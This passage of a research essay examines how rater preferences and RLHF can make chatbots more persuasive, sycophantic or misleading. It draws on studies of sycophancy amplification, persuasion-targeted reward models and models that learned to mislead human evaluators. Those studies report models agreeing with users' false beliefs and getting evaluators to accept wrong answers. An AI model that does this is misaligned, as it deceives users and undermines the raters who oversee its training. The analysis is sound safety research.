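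When candidate responses vary as much in quality as in persuasiveness, selection acts almost entirely on quality, and persuasiveness rises by about a tenth as much as it would if responses were deliberately selected for it. The gain is more than four times as large when the candidates are almost equally good, as they might be when a strong model answers an easy prompt. Training on the same susceptible rater's choices can even make the chatbot less persuasive if good answers tend to be balanced.

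The row with β = 0 shows that raters don't have to be persuaded for training to reward persuasive text. If they like thorough answers, and thorough answers also persuade, selection will favor persuasive answers.

### When a small preference takes over

Training the chatbot itself can change its responses much more than picking among 20 candidates can. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such training affects any response trait that raters slightly favor. In the idealized version of the training, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(kr), where r is the response's reward and k is the strength of the optimization. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model means a larger k.

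Suppose half of a chatbot's answers about downtown travel contain the paragraph in favor of the charge, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The 54% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.16. With k = 1, the share of answers that contain the paragraph rises from 50% to 54%. It reaches 69% with k = 5 and 83% with k = 10, even though the paragraph influenced each rater at most slightly.

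This growth has limits. If only 1% of the original answers contained the paragraph, k = 10 would raise the share to about 5%. Training cannot raise the share if the chatbot never writes the paragraph or always writes it. If answers with the paragraph are worse on average in a way that raters notice, their average reward is lower and moderate training makes them rarer.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, in particular agreement with a user's false belief. They found that the effect of weak optimization depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Agreeing answers can win more comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 58% of the time, and the tenth is so obviously wrong that it loses 98% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 58% chance of winning is a reward lead of 0.32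 and a 2% chance is a deficit of 3.89, so the average lead of agreeing answers is 0.9 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 3.89 = −0.10. Agreeing answers win about 52% of comparisons, but weak optimization still makes agreement rarer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief from the user to factual questions, had a model write 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of N candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the others.

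This shows that reward models can have a bias toward agreement, which further selection then amplifies. It isn't evidence that raters were persuaded, because a rater can reward agreement without changing their opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will favor the answer that confirms it. If they are right, workers who rate their own chats contribute more to the problem than those who rate answers to a stranger's prompt.

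They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making agreement more common. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that does this. However, the penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement, and they didn't test it on a real model. A similar penalty on persuasion would be harder to build, because good explanations that change a reader's mind are persuasive too.

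### A reward model that learned from changed minds

The bottom row of the table, where the reward tracks only persuasiveness, resembles a setup that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025. A version of GPT-4o, trained as a reward model on measured attitude change, picked each of the AI's replies from 12 candidates in the second of their three experiments and from 20 in the third.

This selection made conversations 2.32 percentage points (pp) more persuasive for two open models, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 pp, which could be chance.

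Selection did much less for models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third, for a combined estimate of 0.63 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies. That would reduce the gain from selection, which in the best-of-n calculation is proportional to how much the candidates differ. The gain per standard deviation of the reward model's scores works out to about 1.4 pp for the open models (2.32 / 1.63) and about 0.4 pp for the companies' models in the third experiment (0.80 / 1.87).

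These gains may understate what selection can do, because the candidates for any one reply all came from the same instruction, such as to tell stories. The reward model therefore could not select a list of facts over a story.

Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama conversations by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. Inaccurate claims had no persuasive advantage in these experiments, so the errors look like a side effect of choosing replies with more content.

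This reward model wasn't trained on raters' preferences, so its gains show what selection achieves when persuasion is the target. At β = 0.1, the table suggests that a reward model trained on ratings would achieve about a tenth of the gain, or 0.2 pp for the open models, if candidates vary equally in quality and persuasiveness. If the candidates hardly varied in quality, it would achieve about 45% of the gain, or 1 pp. Both estimates assume that a reward model trained on ratings would pick up persuasiveness as well as this one did.

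The reward model in the experiment evaluated one reply at a time, as raters do in preference labeling, and its choices still changed the outcome of whole conversations. If single-reply ratings favor persuasive replies, the effect could therefore carry over into the chatbot's conversations with users.

The same idea has had less success with single messages. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, to stop it from refusing persuasive tasks, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization on pairs of arguments for the same claim, favoring the argument that had changed its readers' views more. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues and measured their attitudes before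 and after each text.

Training on persuasive arguments raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. Preference optimization raised it only slightly further, to 0.185, and that gain of 0.03 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. A neutral text scored 0.056. GPT-4's personalized persuasive texts scored 0.055, which is hard to reconcile with the studies in which GPT-4's messages clearly persuaded people.

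Dalmiere and colleagues note that they haven't shown the last stage to be useless. The standard deviations they report give a 95% interval of about −0.05 to +0.06 for its benefit. A benefit of 0.06 would have increased the model's advantage over the neutral text by about half. The preference pairs also came from the same data as the stage before, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from that data.

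### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the closest direct test of what training on ratings does to raters. It tested whether people get worse at judging a model's answers after the model has trained on human approval. Participants saw one answer at a time, with no conversation, and decided whether it was correct.

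In the first task, 35 experienced readers judged a model's answers to two-choice questions about long stories. They had three minutes with the story, the question, and the model's answer and argument. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long to read carefully in that time. In the second task, ten computing students had ten minutes to judge a short program, which they could test. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

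For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such stories. The other, a general reward model, had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses to their own prompt. The programming reward checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests and used no human ratings. Passing those tests predicted the students' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as one student's verdict predicted another's (0.63).

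| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Evaluators spent no less time on the trained model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues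 trained on true correctness instead, the model gave more right answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

So a single answer can convince people of something false, and training can make it better at doing so. How far this carries over to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, inspected the code and found that the training on story questions had left out most of the story:

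- The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how an argument sounded.
- The model that wrote the answers saw only the opening. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
- In the programming task, the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the model being trained learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama that could read it, and had the model reason step by step. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer Llama and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

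In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues answer that many companies cut long texts in the same way. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check long documents. Chandna's team replies that the judges in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments, which Wen's team cites as precedent, had other help, such as verified quotations.

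The choice model explains both results. A reward model that isn't given the story can't detect quality, so persuasiveness becomes the main influence on its scores, as in the last row of the table. When it is given the story, correct answers earn higher rewards, and training mostly improves correctness. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They agree that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users, whose feedback differs from that of paid annotators.

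Raters sometimes face the conditions that Wen's team created, such as a long document, a few minutes and a fluent answer. One remedy is to give the judge a critic, a second model that looks for flaws. In tests with AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that at least 70% of judging errors were wrong answers accepted as correct in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats. These errors matter most in training because they reward wrong solutions. The critic helped, but it missed some flaws and invented others.

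### Do raters prefer longer answers?

A longer answer has room for more claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion in the British experiments. If raters prefer longer answers for any reason, training will tend to make the text more persuasive too, as in the row of the table where β is zero.

People who vote on AI answers generally favor longer ones. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two chatbots with web access on their own questions. In a Bradley-Terry model, the coefficient for length was 0.334, so a response one standardized unit longer would win about 58% of the time. On simple factual questions the coefficient was 0.156, or about 54%. *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, reports a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena.

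The preference for longer responses has limits, and in some data it almost disappears. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. The human annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, tended to pick the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

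Raters may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), people often value thorough explanations with supporting evidence, so a reward model with no preference for length might lose something raters want. Length becomes a problem when it substitutes for quality. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to do worse on criteria critical to safety.

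Experts' choices can follow quality closely, though. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practicing lawyers to compare them in pairs. The lawyers picked the better document in 67% of comparisons. Their combined choices ranked the three levels almost exactly as intended, while scores on a detailed checklist barely matched the intended order (average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15). Individual choices were noisy, as in the model with σ = 1, but combining them averaged out most of the noise.

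### Two predictions about what ratings reward

The choice model leaves open whether raters' β is above zero, which depends partly on why conversation persuades. If persuasion requires back-and-forth, reading a finished response won't change the rater's opinions. Single-response labels should then mainly reward content and style, such as whether the response answers the question and how clearly it reads. If persuasion requires only enough information, a single response can supply it, and labels should reward making more claims, including false ones the rater doesn't catch.

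Votes from ordinary users somewhat fit the second prediction. In Search Arena, people favored responses with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as citations that supported the claim next to them (0.285). Miroyan and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Longer answers probably contain more citations of both kinds, and a claim can be true even if the citation next to it doesn't support it.

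By contrast, the expert researchers who voted in *SciArena* clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 of those votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, accounting for several features at once. When a response had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. More varied sources raised the chance by 1.8 points, and more unique content raised it by 4.2. Length had no detectable effect in these votes, but it mattered a good deal in a second dataset of 169 expert comparisons. Experts in that dataset also marked down responses whose citations didn't match the reference list.

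These results suggest that quantity affects ratings more when raters can't or don't check what they read. None of them can show whether the raters were persuaded, because nobody measured their opinions. A preference for long, well-sourced answers also fits the first prediction, since length and citations are part of an answer's content and style.

An experiment could distinguish between the predictions by varying the number of claims and their accuracy while keeping length and tone fixed. Raters would compare each version with the same rival response. Other people would read the versions without rating them, then state their opinions on the topic. A control group would state its opinions without reading anything on the topic.

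| Result | If influence needs turns | If quantity of information is enough |
|---|---|---|
| More claims, same length | opinions don't move, and raters choose it more often only if they find it more useful | opinions move further, and raters choose it more often |
| Some claims false, raters can't check | opinions don't move | opinions move as far as with true claims, and raters choose it as often |
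| Some claims false, raters can check | raters choose it less often | raters choose it less often |

The experiment would also give a rough value for β. Suppose the version with more claims is one standard deviation more persuasive, and raters choose it 54% of the time over a version they otherwise consider equally good. Then β is about 0.1, and the gains in the first row of the best-of-n table would apply. If the extra claims change readers' opinions but not raters' choices, β is close to zero, and any growth in persuasiveness during training would have to come from something else that raters like.
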